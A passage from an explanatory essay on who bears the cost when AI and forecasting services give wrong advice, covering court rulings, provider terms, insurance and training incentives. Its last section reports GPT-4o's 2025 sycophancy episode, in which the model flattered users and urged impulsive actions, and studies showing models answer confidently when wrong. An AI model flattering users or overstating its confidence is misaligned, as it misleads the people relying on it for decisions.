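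The taskforce also suggests that an application's developer may be more likely to have taken on a duty if it has actively issued updates to reduce risks. This seems to reward neglect, because a firm that never repairs its frost model would be safer from lawsuits than one that does. A&O Shearman think other pressures will probably outweigh that incentive. Leaving known errors in place makes a harmful mistake more likely, and if a court finds that the firm owed a duty anyway, the failure to update could itself count as carelessness.

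Some deployers, including hospitals and employers, have certain duties that they cannot pass on to whoever does the work. A hospital trust could be liable for a fault in a diagnostic tool even if it had taken every reasonable step, and would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. Ordinarily, nobody owes an orchard owner such a duty.

### German injunctions against Google

German courts have moved faster than English ones, but mostly in cases about false statements about people and companies. On 20 January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a German publishing house and the German word for "scam", which autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, answered that yes, the firm was known for dubious business practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. The system had mixed up the publisher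 with unrelated companies. Its first listed source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publisher.

In its judgment of 28 May, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, prohibited Google from repeating most of these statements about the publisher and a related company, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. German law usually gives search engines considerable protection, requiring them to act only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The court held that this protection did not cover the overviews, because Google's system had written its own answer, with its own structure and claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court also reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet but can manage without AI summaries.

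Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links to check. The court replied that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally excuse the person who made it, and that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Sellers of forecasts face the same difficulty if they advertise an app as a way to save time and then argue in court that a careful grower would have consulted other services.

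The publishers had complained to Google in February, first by letter and email and then through its online form. A search after the first complaint still produced a similar text, so the judges did not have to decide whether Google was responsible before it received a complaint, although they considered that possibility.

Google has appealed, according to Nieuws.nl's *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid* (2026). Other German courts have ruled similarly. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that rest on different statutes, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. A court in Aachen later issued an injunction over Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the system had attributed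 another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and that Google declined to act when the doctor complained.

These rulings would not get the orchard owner any money. The Munich court issued an injunction, which does not require fault under German law but would come too late to help with last night's forecast. The false statements in that case were also about the publishers themselves, whereas the owner relied on a false forecast. Under section 675 of the German Civil Code, someone who gives advice or a recommendation does not have to compensate a person who follows it, unless a contract, a tort or another law creates that duty.

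### The European product liability directive

Product liability does not depend on carelessness. Under the European Union's 2024 directive, a manufacturer must compensate people for certain harm caused by a defective product even if it took every care. The directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. If a case is so technical that the claimant would struggle to prove it, a court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm.

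Even so, the orchard owner would probably recover nothing. The directive covers death, personal injury, and damage to property or data, but not pure economic loss. It also excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, such as a commercial apple crop. Only individuals can claim, which also rules out an orchard that operates as a company. A family that grows apples in its garden for its own use would have a better case.

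Another obstacle for the family would be that the directive does not treat information as a product. The EU's Court of Justice had already reached this position under the older rules, in a 2021 case about an Austrian newspaper. The newspaper had told readers with rheumatic pain to leave a poultice of grated horseradish on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice injured her foot. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because nothing was wrong with the printed paper itself.

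It is unclear how this applies to a frost app. The app is software, and a programming error that reverses the sign of the temperature looks like a defect. But the app, like the newspaper, harms the user through the information it gives. A manufacturer could argue that its software worked as designed and the forecast was simply wrong. A claimant could reply that the software's entire purpose is to produce sound forecasts. With a well-made probabilistic model, there is also the problem that frost should occasionally follow a 10% forecast.

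The EU also proposed a separate AI liability directive to make fault-based claims easier, but later dropped it. Strict product liability is narrower still in the UK. Whittaker explains that it currently applies to AI only inside physical products, such as robots, and that the Law Commission intends to review whether it should cover pure software.

### The United States

American law also lets people recover some financial losses caused by careless information. Under the widely followed rule, those who supply information in the course of business to guide other people's business transactions owe a duty only to the people they meant to guide and those they knew a recipient would pass the information to. A frost service with paying growers fits this rule better than a chatbot that answers anyone's questions on any subject. Government forecasters, by contrast, have the immunity that protected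 the Weather Service.

In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia state court treated warnings about AI errors very differently from the Munich court. When a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, it generated a false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, relying partly on the company's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, the journalist's own disbelief, and the lack of evidence that OpenAI had been careless. A user who lost money on a forecast would have to show that relying on it was reasonable despite similar warnings.

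Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. In 2025 Senators Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers under a federal product liability law. Senator Lummis introduced the RISE Act the same year. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, if the developers publish information about how those systems work.

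The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act on accuracy claims before anyone proves a loss. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when it had scored 53% in tests on general text. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable evidence. A provider that advertised well-calibrated frost forecasts could face the same demand for evidence, and the Commission could examine thousands of forecasts instead of a single wrong one. But this rule applies only to accuracy claims, so it would not cover a provider that published no figures.

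### What happens if only missed frosts cost money

A provider may forecast more accurately if it has to pay for its mistakes, but that depends on which mistakes it pays for. Suppose the frost service owes the owner $10,000 whenever frost follows a forecast below 20%, and nothing for a false alarm. Suppose also that the owner protects the crop whenever the forecast is 20% or more.

On a night when the service believes the chance of frost is 5%, it would pay an average of $500 if it forecast honestly. It would pay nothing if it forecast 20%, so it forecasts 20%. The owner then spends $2,000 to prevent an average loss of $500. The service saves an average of $500, but together they are $1,500 worse off on average.

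The same reasoning applies whenever the service estimates any chance of frost above zero. Over the 200 spring nights described earlier, it would never forecast below 20%. An owner who believed the forecasts would spend $400,000 on protection, compared with a total cost of $250,000 under the accurate service. An owner who recognized that the warnings were exaggerated would ignore them and lose $300,000 to frost, with no right to compensation because no forecast was below 20%.

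On a night with a 10% chance of frost, an honest forecast would cost a service $1,000 on average. Warning of frost every night might lose it customers, but the fear of losing one who pays $1 a forecast is unlikely to outweigh that cost.

One remedy is to make the provider pay for both missed frosts and false alarms, but only what each one costs the owner. A missed frost costs the owner $8,000, net of the $2,000 saved by not protecting the crop, and a false alarm costs $2,000. The table shows the provider's average payment for one night under each rule.

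| Chance of frost the service believes | One-sided rule: forecast below 20% | One-sided rule: forecast of 20% or more | Two-sided rule: forecast below 20% | Two-sided rule: forecast of 20% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $500 | $0 | $400 | $1,900 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $0 | $800 | $1,800 |
| 30% | $3,000 | $0 | $2,400 | $1,400 |

Under the two-sided rule, the service pays less when its forecast is on the same side of 20% as the chance it believes. The exact number still does not matter, because the service pays the same whether it forecasts 5% or 15%. It would matter if the service had to publish one forecast for many customers with different thresholds, because a false number would then fall on the wrong side of some customers' thresholds.

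Both rules in the table also make the service insure the owner against the weather, which ordinary liability law does not do.

### How a fault standard changes the incentive

Under negligence, by contrast, the service is not liable for a frost if it honestly reports a well-grounded estimate of 5%. It therefore has much less reason to say 20%. Deliberately raising the number would also be a misstatement, for which the owner could in principle claim the wasted $2,000.

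The service still has an incentive to exaggerate, because courts make mistakes. Judges see the frozen orchard but not the nineteen similar nights without frost. If a court wrongly blamed the service for one in ten of the frosts that followed its careful 5% forecasts, and awarded $8,000 each time, honest forecasting would cost the service an average of $40 a night before legal fees. That is far less than $500, but more than the service earns from a $1 forecast.

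False alarms are also unlikely to produce enough lawsuits to balance those over missed frosts. A grower who is told there is a 20% chance of frost and sees none has no reason to suspect the forecast, since that should happen on four nights out of five. It might take a hundred nights with that forecast to show that the service had been saying 20% when its own estimate was 5%. Few people would sue over $2,000 of fuel, and courts are least willing to compensate purely financial losses of this kind. In practice, even a fault standard tends to punish missed frosts more than false alarms. The evidence on whether this makes forecasters too cautious is mixed, as the dispute over credit ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act showed.

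Negligence liability can give a careless provider a strong reason to improve. Suppose a court decides that any competent firm would have noticed and corrected the error in the service that halved every probability. On the 50 riskier nights, the service forecast a 15% chance of frost instead of 30%, the owner did nothing, and 15 frosts followed. At $8,000 per frost, the provider owes $120,000. A fee based on the Brier score, at the earlier rate of $100, would have cost the provider only $150 more than it would have cost an accurate service.

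But $120,000 is also more than the owner's net loss from the halved probabilities, which was $50,000, because the owner saved $70,000 by not paying for protection on the 35 riskier nights without frost. A court that heard each frost as a separate claim would not normally subtract those savings. Most people never sue, however. If the owner won damages for only six of the fifteen frosts, the provider would pay $48,000, slightly less than the $50,000 loss it caused.

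Negligence law also provides no remedy for forecast errors that don't change the decision. A provider that forecasts 10% whenever it should forecast 19% can be badly miscalibrated for years without owing this owner anything.

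## Shifting the risk by contract and insurance

An orchard owner who signs up for a frost app or a chatbot accepts its terms, which can reduce a valid $8,000 claim to a few hundred dollars. In a disclaimer, the provider states that it has not promised a given quality. A liability cap limits the total it will pay. An indemnity requires one party to cover the other's losses from third-party lawsuits. A performance warranty favours the customer, because the provider promises to meet a stated standard and owes a remedy if it doesn't.

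Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services as they apply to consumers in the European Union. All six disclaimed any guarantee of quality and made users responsible for the outputs, whether or not the users paid.

### What users agree to

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside Europe, OpenAI does not promise accuracy, and users agree to evaluate each output before use and to bear the "sole risk" of using it. Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users acknowledge that they should not rely on an output without independently confirming its accuracy.

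The owner has no obvious way to confirm a 10% chance of frost. Another service might give 25%, but only a long record of forecasts from both would show which was better calibrated. The clause still helps the provider in court, because a user who agreed to check the forecast will struggle to argue that relying on it alone was reasonable.

Both companies also prohibit some of the uses people most want forecasts for. OpenAI's users may not use output about a person to make decisions about credit or insurance, so a lender that bases a loan decision on ChatGPT's forecast of whether the applicant will repay breaks the terms even if it loses no money. Anthropic's users may not rely on Claude to trade securities or to get advice about commodities, which seems to rule out asking it whether to hedge against a fall in crop prices.

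The terms then limit which losses a customer can recover. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential losses, including lost profits, and would probably argue that $10,000 of unsold fruit falls into that category. Anthropic excludes direct losses as well and caps its liability. The cap matters where the law does not allow a complete exclusion.

The table gives the caps in both companies' terms. The last column assumes the owner has paid $20 a month for at least a year.

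| Terms | Most the provider will pay | Free user | Owner paying $20 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $240 |
| Anthropic, consumers in the US and some other countries | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | $100 | $120 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, business agreements | 12 months' fees | $0 | $240 |

Other developers have similar limits. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, lists xAI's cap as the greater of $100 or the fees paid. ConductAtlas, an archive of such documents, quotes a Google clause that sets the cap at no less than $200.

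The highest figure in the table, $240, is only 3% of the $8,000 that the careless forecast cost the owner. The cap stays the same however bad the forecast was. A provider that expects to pay $240 for a careless error saves only that amount by preventing one.

AI agents leave the user with more of the risk, because they act as well as advise. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for what its personal agents, called "dots", do and buy on their behalf, and for supervising them as closely as the possible consequences require. If a dot misjudges the chance of frost and orders $2,000 of heater fuel, the user pays for it.

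### Better terms for European consumers

OpenAI accepts more responsibility in Europe. Its *Europe Terms of Use* commit it to using reasonable skill and care, and make it responsible for losses that it causes by breaking the terms or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. This is close to the duty a court would impose in a negligence case.

But an addendum for business use takes precedence over those terms. It restores the exclusion of lost profits and the cap of 12 months' fees or $100, and it applies California law. A family growing apples in a Kent garden would therefore have better terms than a commercial orchard next door, even if both received the same forecast from the same model.

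Anthropic has separate consumer terms for the UK. They do not exclude liability for death or injury caused by Anthropic's negligence, for fraud, or for anything else that the law forbids it to exclude. In the previous UK version, which applied from May 2025, Anthropic accepted liability for foreseeable losses up to the greater of six months' fees or £100, but not for loss of profit or business.

### The frost app and its developer

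A deployer that builds an app that forecasts frost on someone else's model signs a business agreement with the developer. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement makes the customer solely responsible for judging whether outputs are accurate. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual assertions in outputs without checking them. It is unclear whether a forecast of a 10% chance of frost counts as a factual assertion.

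Suppose the app pays the developer $5,000 a year and has 1,000 growers. One night the model's overconfidence costs each grower $8,000, or $8 million in all. If the growers win their claims against the app, the app can recover at most $5,000 from the developer, or $5 per grower. ConductAtlas found that OpenAI's business terms still included the 12-month cap in October 2026.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement lifts the liability cap for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. A developer might therefore lose the cap's protection if it had measured its model's overconfidence and kept selling the model as reliable. Gross negligence or wilful misconduct would be harder to prove if the developer had never measured the overconfidence, although a court could decide that failing to test at all was grossly negligent.

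The indemnities can leave the app's developer worse off. If growers sue OpenAI over the app's forecasts, the developer must cover OpenAI's costs, because the indemnity includes claims about applications that customers build. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower and covers claims related to the data customers supply, such as readings from a broken sensor, and claims that arise from breaking its usage rules. Under OpenAI's terms for individuals, a business user also has to cover claims by third parties, so an orchard owner could have to pay OpenAI's legal costs if the packing house sued over the missing fruit.

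Both developers do accept one large risk from their models' outputs. They will defend business customers against third-party claims of intellectual property infringement, and the liability caps do not apply to that promise. Developers choose their own training data, so they can probably judge the copyright risk better than the risk of a wrong forecast, where the losses depend on how each user acts on it.

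The only performance warranty in OpenAI's agreement is that the service will match its documentation in all material respects. If the documentation included calibration figures, a model that fell far short of them might breach that warranty. Neither company warrants calibration directly.

### Clauses that courts may refuse

Courts do not enforce every clause that limits liability. Klein and Pielke, who reviewed American law for private weather forecasters in 2002, wrote that a forecaster can generally limit its liability for ordinary negligence. Courts are often hostile to such clauses when the forecaster caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or when the customer had little bargaining power. They also interpret unclear wording against the professional who wrote it, and in some places they accept a cap at an agreed amount but not a complete exclusion of liability.

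California law governs many of the AI contracts described here, and its Civil Code voids clauses that excuse people from liability for their own fraud or wilful injury. If a frost service deliberately reported a 20% chance of frost when it believed the chance was 5%, the liability cap might not protect it. An error caused by a broken sensor would usually count as ordinary negligence, and the cap is more likely to hold in that case.

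In England, under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business can exclude liability for financial loss or property damage caused by its negligence only if the exclusion is reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989), a surveyor carelessly valued a modest house for a mortgage lender. The buyer relied on the report, and a chimney later collapsed. The House of Lords refused to enforce the surveyor's disclaimer. Lord Griffiths considered whether the parties had equal bargaining power, whether the buyer could reasonably have got advice elsewhere, how difficult the task was, and who could better bear the loss, including by insuring against it.

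The answers to those questions are mixed for a frost app. A grower cannot negotiate with the app's provider, and the provider can insure against the app's mistakes more easily than the grower can. But the grower can check a public forecast for free, and forecasting frost is harder than noticing an unsupported chimney. A court would also probably have less sympathy for a commercial orchard than for someone buying a home. The EU's product liability directive bars manufacturers from contracting out of it, but it does not cover damage to commercial crops.

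The clauses on disputes may matter as much as the cap. OpenAI's users outside Europe agree to arbitration and give up class actions, unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days. They can still use small claims courts. When at least 25 people with the same lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration service handles the claims in batches of up to 50, so 1,000 growers would need 20 batches. Growers could pool some evidence within a batch, which helps because one orchard's record is rarely enough to prove miscalibration. But at $240 each, the 1,000 growers could recover only $240,000 of their $8 million, and that amount would have to justify the cost of experts and lawyers.

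### How the weather business compares

Klein and Pielke advised private forecasters to use limitation clauses, warn customers plainly that forecasting is not exact, and check their own forecasts rigorously. Such checks can also give customers realistic expectations. Klein and Pielke added that a company that advertises its accuracy increases its exposure if it can't support the claim.

A forecasting firm and an airline or power company can negotiate a limitation clause as two businesses, and the client can pay more for a higher limit. Most people who use a chatbot accept standard terms and cannot buy a $10,000 limit for an extra fee. Their weaker bargaining power gives courts more reason to scrutinize an AI provider's cap, although a large company that buys access to a model may be able to negotiate.

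Klein and Pielke also describe American cases about life care contracts, in which an elderly person pays a retirement community a lump sum for care until death, with the amount based on life expectancy tables. When residents died soon after paying, courts generally upheld the contracts. The tables give only averages, and each side had accepted the risk that the resident would live longer or less long than predicted.

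Courts should readily enforce a clause that leaves the owner with the loss when frost follows a careful forecast that put its chance at 10%, because the owner knew that frost would sometimes follow such a forecast. A clause that also covers losses from a broken sensor is different, because it makes the owner bear the risk of a fault that only the provider could see or repair.

### Insurance for AI errors

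One view is that professional liability insurance protects forecasters better than any contract clause, because the insurer also defends the lawsuit. Such a policy covers claims for careless work, though it may exclude fraud. It pays only what the forecaster legally owes, so an owner whose property is damaged by frost gets nothing from it if the forecast was wrong but carefully made.

Some insurers have designed cover specifically for AI. Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, began covering AI performance in 2018. Its product, aiSure, backs the performance guarantees that AI sellers give their customers, and Munich Re pays if the system misses the agreed level. In 2025 the Canadian start-up Armilla launched a liability policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London for companies facing claims over an underperforming AI tool. The payment depends on how far the tool's performance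 has fallen from its initial level, for example from 95% correct answers to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that launched publicly the same year, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits.

A trigger based on the share of correct answers works poorly for probability forecasts. Over the 200 spring nights described earlier, a service that forecast "no frost" every night would be right on 170 of them, or 85%, while leaving the owner with $300,000 of losses. It could do this every year without its measured performance falling. An insurer could instead base the trigger on the Brier score or a calibration test, if both sides agreed beforehand on which weather station to use and which nights to count.

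Other insurers have been withdrawing cover for AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, produced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion covering almost any use of AI for some of its policies for professionals and company directors. A frost app company whose policy contained Berkley's exclusion would have no cover for the forecasts it sells. Under Verisk's clauses, cover might depend on whether a weather model counts as generative AI.

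### When all the losses arrive together

Insurance works best when many customers face independent risks. Suppose 1,000 growers each have an independent 10% chance of frost, leave their crops unprotected, and buy a policy that pays $10,000 if frost comes. The insurer expects 100 claims, or $1 million, and can charge each grower $1,000 plus its costs. Claims will exceed about $1.22 million on one such night in a hundred, so the premiums plus a $220,000 reserve will nearly always cover them.

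Now suppose that all the growers rely on a model that gives a 10% chance of frost when the true chance is 30%. If the orchards are far apart and the frosts are still independent, the insurer should expect $3 million of claims instead of $1 million. Signing up more growers evens out the luck of individual orchards, but it does not correct this shortfall, because the forecast for each new orchard has the same error.

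If the growers also share the same cold air, either all the orchards freeze or none do.

| Frosts across the 1,000 orchards | True chance of frost | Average claims | Claims on a one-in-a-hundred night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | $1 million | $1.22 million |
| Independent | 30% | $3 million | $3.34 million |
| All together | 10% | $1 million | $10 million |
| All together | 30% | $3 million | $10 million |

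In the last row, the insurer has collected $1 million and faces claims of $10 million on three nights in ten.

A liability insurer could also face many claims at once, even if it avoids covering neighbours. It might treat a frost app, a tax adviser and a property valuer as unrelated risks when all three use the same language model, so that one fault could lead to claims against all of them. To know how much it could lose at once, the insurer would have to add up its exposure by model as well as by customer, and know when a customer switched models.

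Property insurers have already faced losses that hit many customers at once. Hurricane Andrew caused more than $25 billion of damage when it struck Florida in August 1992, and Klein and Pielke report that ten insurers became insolvent afterwards. When others tried to drop customers, the state banned them from cancelling or refusing to renew policies because of hurricane risk, unless keeping the customers created an unreasonable risk of insolvency. No insurer had to accept a "probable maximum loss" from one hurricane that exceeded its surplus.

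A Prudential insurance company went to court over what that phrase meant. The state argued that it referred to the chance of such a hurricane in the near future. The court acknowledged that nobody could predict when the storm would come, only that one was reasonably probable at some time during a stated period. Hurricane insurers have a long record of past storms to work from, but an insurer covering an AI model may lack a comparable record, because the developer may replace the model before its worst errors appear.

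### Whether insurers would enforce calibration

Insurers could in principle test a provider's forecasts and charge more for bad ones, which customers and courts find difficult. This could give providers a large incentive to improve. The service that halved every probability could owe $120,000 for 15 frosts, so an insurer that expected to pay all 15 claims would charge it $120,000 more than a calibrated service. The provider could avoid the extra charge by doubling its probabilities.

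If the premium doesn't depend on calibration, insurance instead weakens the provider's incentive to correct the error, because the provider pays the same premium either way and the insurer pays the damages. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the cost. A deductible, the part of each claim that the insured firm pays itself, restores some of the incentive. With a deductible of $1,000 a claim, the halved service would still owe $15,000.

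The insurer needs enough data to set the right premium. If outcomes at 1,000 orchards were independent, a single night would reveal a large calibration error. But 1,000 orchards under the same cold air provide little more evidence than one, and the shared weather also makes the insurer's losses larger. The insurer could check a model's forecasts for past springs, but the model's training data may include the results.

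Even a well-informed insurer would care more about claims than calibration. Because growers rarely sue over wasted fuel, a service that warned of a 20% chance of frost every night would cost its insurer almost nothing, however much its customers overspent on protection. An insurer trying to reduce claims might encourage the warnings or ask for stronger disclaimers. It would have reason to penalise exaggerated risks only if false alarms led to payouts or if the policy used a calibration test.

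The contracts further weaken the insurer's incentive to spend money measuring the halved service's overconfidence, because the insurer has little to lose from it if each grower can recover at most $240.

### Firms that cannot pay

A court can order a small company to pay $8 million, but the company may not have the money. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem. A firm that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, because other people bear the losses it can't cover. Strumpf's bookmakers faced a similar limit in their reserves.

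Suppose the company behind the frost app has assets of $500,000 and no insurance. Each year there is a 5% chance of a night when a careless error costs its 1,000 growers a total of $8 million, and spending $100,000 a year on testing would reduce that chance to 1%. The testing is worthwhile because it would prevent an average of $320,000 of harm a year. But the company can lose only its $500,000, so testing would save it an average of $20,000 a year, and it does not test. If the bad night comes, each grower receives about $500.

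Compulsory insurance can correct this if the premium reflects the risk. Leaving out the insurer's costs and profit, cover for the full $8 million would cost the app $400,000 a year without testing and $80,000 with it, so the app would buy the testing. The testing and the lower premium would together cost $180 per grower each year. The app could no longer charge $1 a forecast, but the accurate service is worth far more than $180 a year to an orchard.

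A low legal minimum for insurance would not make the testing worthwhile. If the law required $1 million of cover, the testing would save the app company an average of only $60,000 a year in premiums and losses to its own assets. Its cover and assets must total $2.5 million before the testing pays for itself. Lawmakers could create the same incentive by making firms hold more capital, or by making the developer pay whatever a bankrupt deployer cannot. A large developer could absorb an $8 million loss more easily than a frost app company could, although standard business terms put almost all of that loss on the app company.

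The strongest argument against compulsory cover is that insurers might refuse to sell it. The requirement would then effectively ban small providers, including careful ones. Lawmakers would face the same pressure to retreat as the American regulator did in 2010, when rating agencies refused to accept liability and the bond market stopped. If insurers sold the cover at a flat price, careful providers would subsidise careless ones, and no provider would have a new reason to test its system.

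Compulsory insurance also does little unless the law restricts liability caps. If each grower had accepted a $240 cap, the app's provider would owe them at most $240,000 in total after the $8 million freeze. It could pay that from its own assets and stay in business.

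## What AI advisers are rewarded for

Damages and insurance currently put little pressure on AI providers to give honest probabilities. How a provider earns its money and what it rewards its model for during training matter more. In the later stages of training, the model writes responses to many prompts, software gives each response a score called a reward, and the provider adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely.

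The company receives the subscription money, and the model receives the reward during training. These incentives are connected because the company chooses what to reward and which version of the model to release, and it wants customers to like the result. Either incentive can still discourage calibrated forecasts without the other. A company that sells subscriptions could train its model only on forecasting scores, and a charity could train one that flatters people.

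### What each kind of income pays for

Businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) lists that Google model at $4 and $20, before a launch discount. At OpenAI's output price, a 2,000-token answer about tonight's frost brings in 8 cents whether the forecast is 10% or 30%, and a 20-token "I don't know" brings in less than a tenth of a cent.

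Charging by length might tempt a provider to pad its answers, but business customers can see what they spend and compare it with rivals' prices. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index at about 15% of the cost per task.

A subscriber pays a fixed amount, such as $20 a month, so longer answers add to the provider's costs but not its revenue. Plans therefore have usage limits, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes shorter outputs as a way to get more done within them. Keeping the subscriber matters far more to the provider. If an honest "I don't know" makes the orchard owner one percentage point more likely to cancel, and the owner would otherwise stay another year, that answer costs the provider $2.40 on average, or 30 times the list price of the 2,000-token answer. A forecast of 10% when the true chance is 30% costs the provider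 nothing unless the owner notices.

An AI adviser funded by advertising earns more when people visit it more often. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. If a frost app earns 2 cents per visit, a forecast that the night is safe earns 2 cents and lets the user go to bed. A forecast that tells the user to check again every hour might earn 16 cents. Some of those extra visits would be useful, because frost forecasts improve as the night goes on. But advertising rewards the app more for keeping users uncertain than for giving a confident answer, which may even end the visit.

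A commission pays the provider only when the user buys something. When OpenAI added a checkout to ChatGPT in September 2025, merchants paid it a fee on each completed purchase. Suppose a provider earns a 5% commission, or $100, whenever its assistant orders $2,000 of heater fuel. The provider earns nothing if the assistant forecasts 10% or says "I don't know", but earns the full $100 if it forecasts just over 20%. Charging the provider $100 times its Brier score, as in the earlier examples, would do little to discourage it from inflating the forecast, because raising a forecast from below 20% to that level adds at most about $4 to the expected penalty.

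The table leaves out any effect on whether the customer comes back.

| Source of income | Confident answer | Honest "I don't know" | Short visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage charge | Pays by length | Pays almost nothing | Pays little |
| Subscription | Pays nothing extra | Pays nothing extra | Saves computing costs |
| Advertising | Pays for the visit | Pays for the visit | Pays less than a long or repeated one |
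| Commission | Pays if the user buys | Usually pays nothing | Pays in full if the user buys |

Calibration can affect all four through reputation. A crop insurer that buys access to a model can test it against thousands of past claims and switch to a competitor if the probabilities are poor. An orchard owner who sees only a few frosts each spring has too little data to do this, and is more likely to judge the service by how helpful each answer seemed.

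### Approval and flattery

Companies also use customers' reactions in training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

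The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In some cases, the model's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the flattering update. The new version did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and released the update because of the users' reactions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It later promised to block releases over problems of this kind even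 when user trials look good.

The case is good evidence that rewarding approval can change how a model behaves, although OpenAI had changed several things at once and could not say how much each contributed. It also shows that concern for reputation can make a company act quickly, since OpenAI withdrew the update within days. But flattery is easy to notice in a single conversation, while an overconfident frost forecast looks the same as a good one.

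Approval is a poor reward for forecasts even when users wait to see the outcome before rating them. Suppose the owner faces 100 nights with a 30% chance of frost, would rather leave the heaters off, and resents paying for fuel that turns out to be unnecessary. One assistant agrees every time that the crop will be fine, and the owner leaves the heaters off. It gets a thumbs-up on the 70 mornings without frost damage and a thumbs-down on the other 30. Another assistant gives the 30% chance each time, and the owner runs the heaters. It gets a thumbs-down on the 70 mornings when the fuel wasn't needed and a thumbs-up on the other 30. The first assistant gets 70% approval and costs the owner $300,000, while the second gets 30% and costs $200,000. The more costly assistant gets the higher approval because every rating counts equally, even though a lost crop costs five times as much as a night's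 fuel.

Companies pay people to compare AI models' answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), a review of research on language models, reports that these people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Training a model on their preferences can teach it to sound sure, whether or not it has good grounds.

Models often sound sure when they are wrong. In tests described in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models used a hedge such as "possibly" or "I think" in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedging was only weak evidence of error, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones.

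Some of the questions left out a necessary detail, as if an owner had asked about frost "in the valley" without saying which valley. When the models answered such questions anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time. They mentioned the missing detail or stated their assumptions before answering in only 27 of 471 answers. These results fit the idea that training rewards confidence, but they don't establish it, because the study measured the models' behavior without varying their training.

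### Why right-or-wrong tests reward guessing

Developers also use tests with known answers, both to train models and to advertise them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests help explain why models make up facts. According to the paper, some false statements are a natural statistical result of early training, because a model that can't tell true statements from false ones on a subject will sometimes produce false ones. The errors then persist because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so developers end up with models that guess when unsure, as students do in exams.

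Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns 0. Over a whole test, this can change the rankings. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 600 of 1,000 questions. If one answers "I don't know" to the other 400, it scores 60%. If the other guesses on those 400 and gets 10% right, it scores 64% but gives 360 wrong answers.

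A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. If a wrong answer costs k points and the chance of being right is q, the average score from guessing is:

q − k(1 − q)

If a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and scores 0 for abstaining, then answering with a probability q of being right has an expected score of q − k(1 − q). This is above zero only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). For a guess with a 10% chance of success, any penalty above one-ninth of a point makes abstaining better. To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 4 points for 80% and 9 points for 90%.

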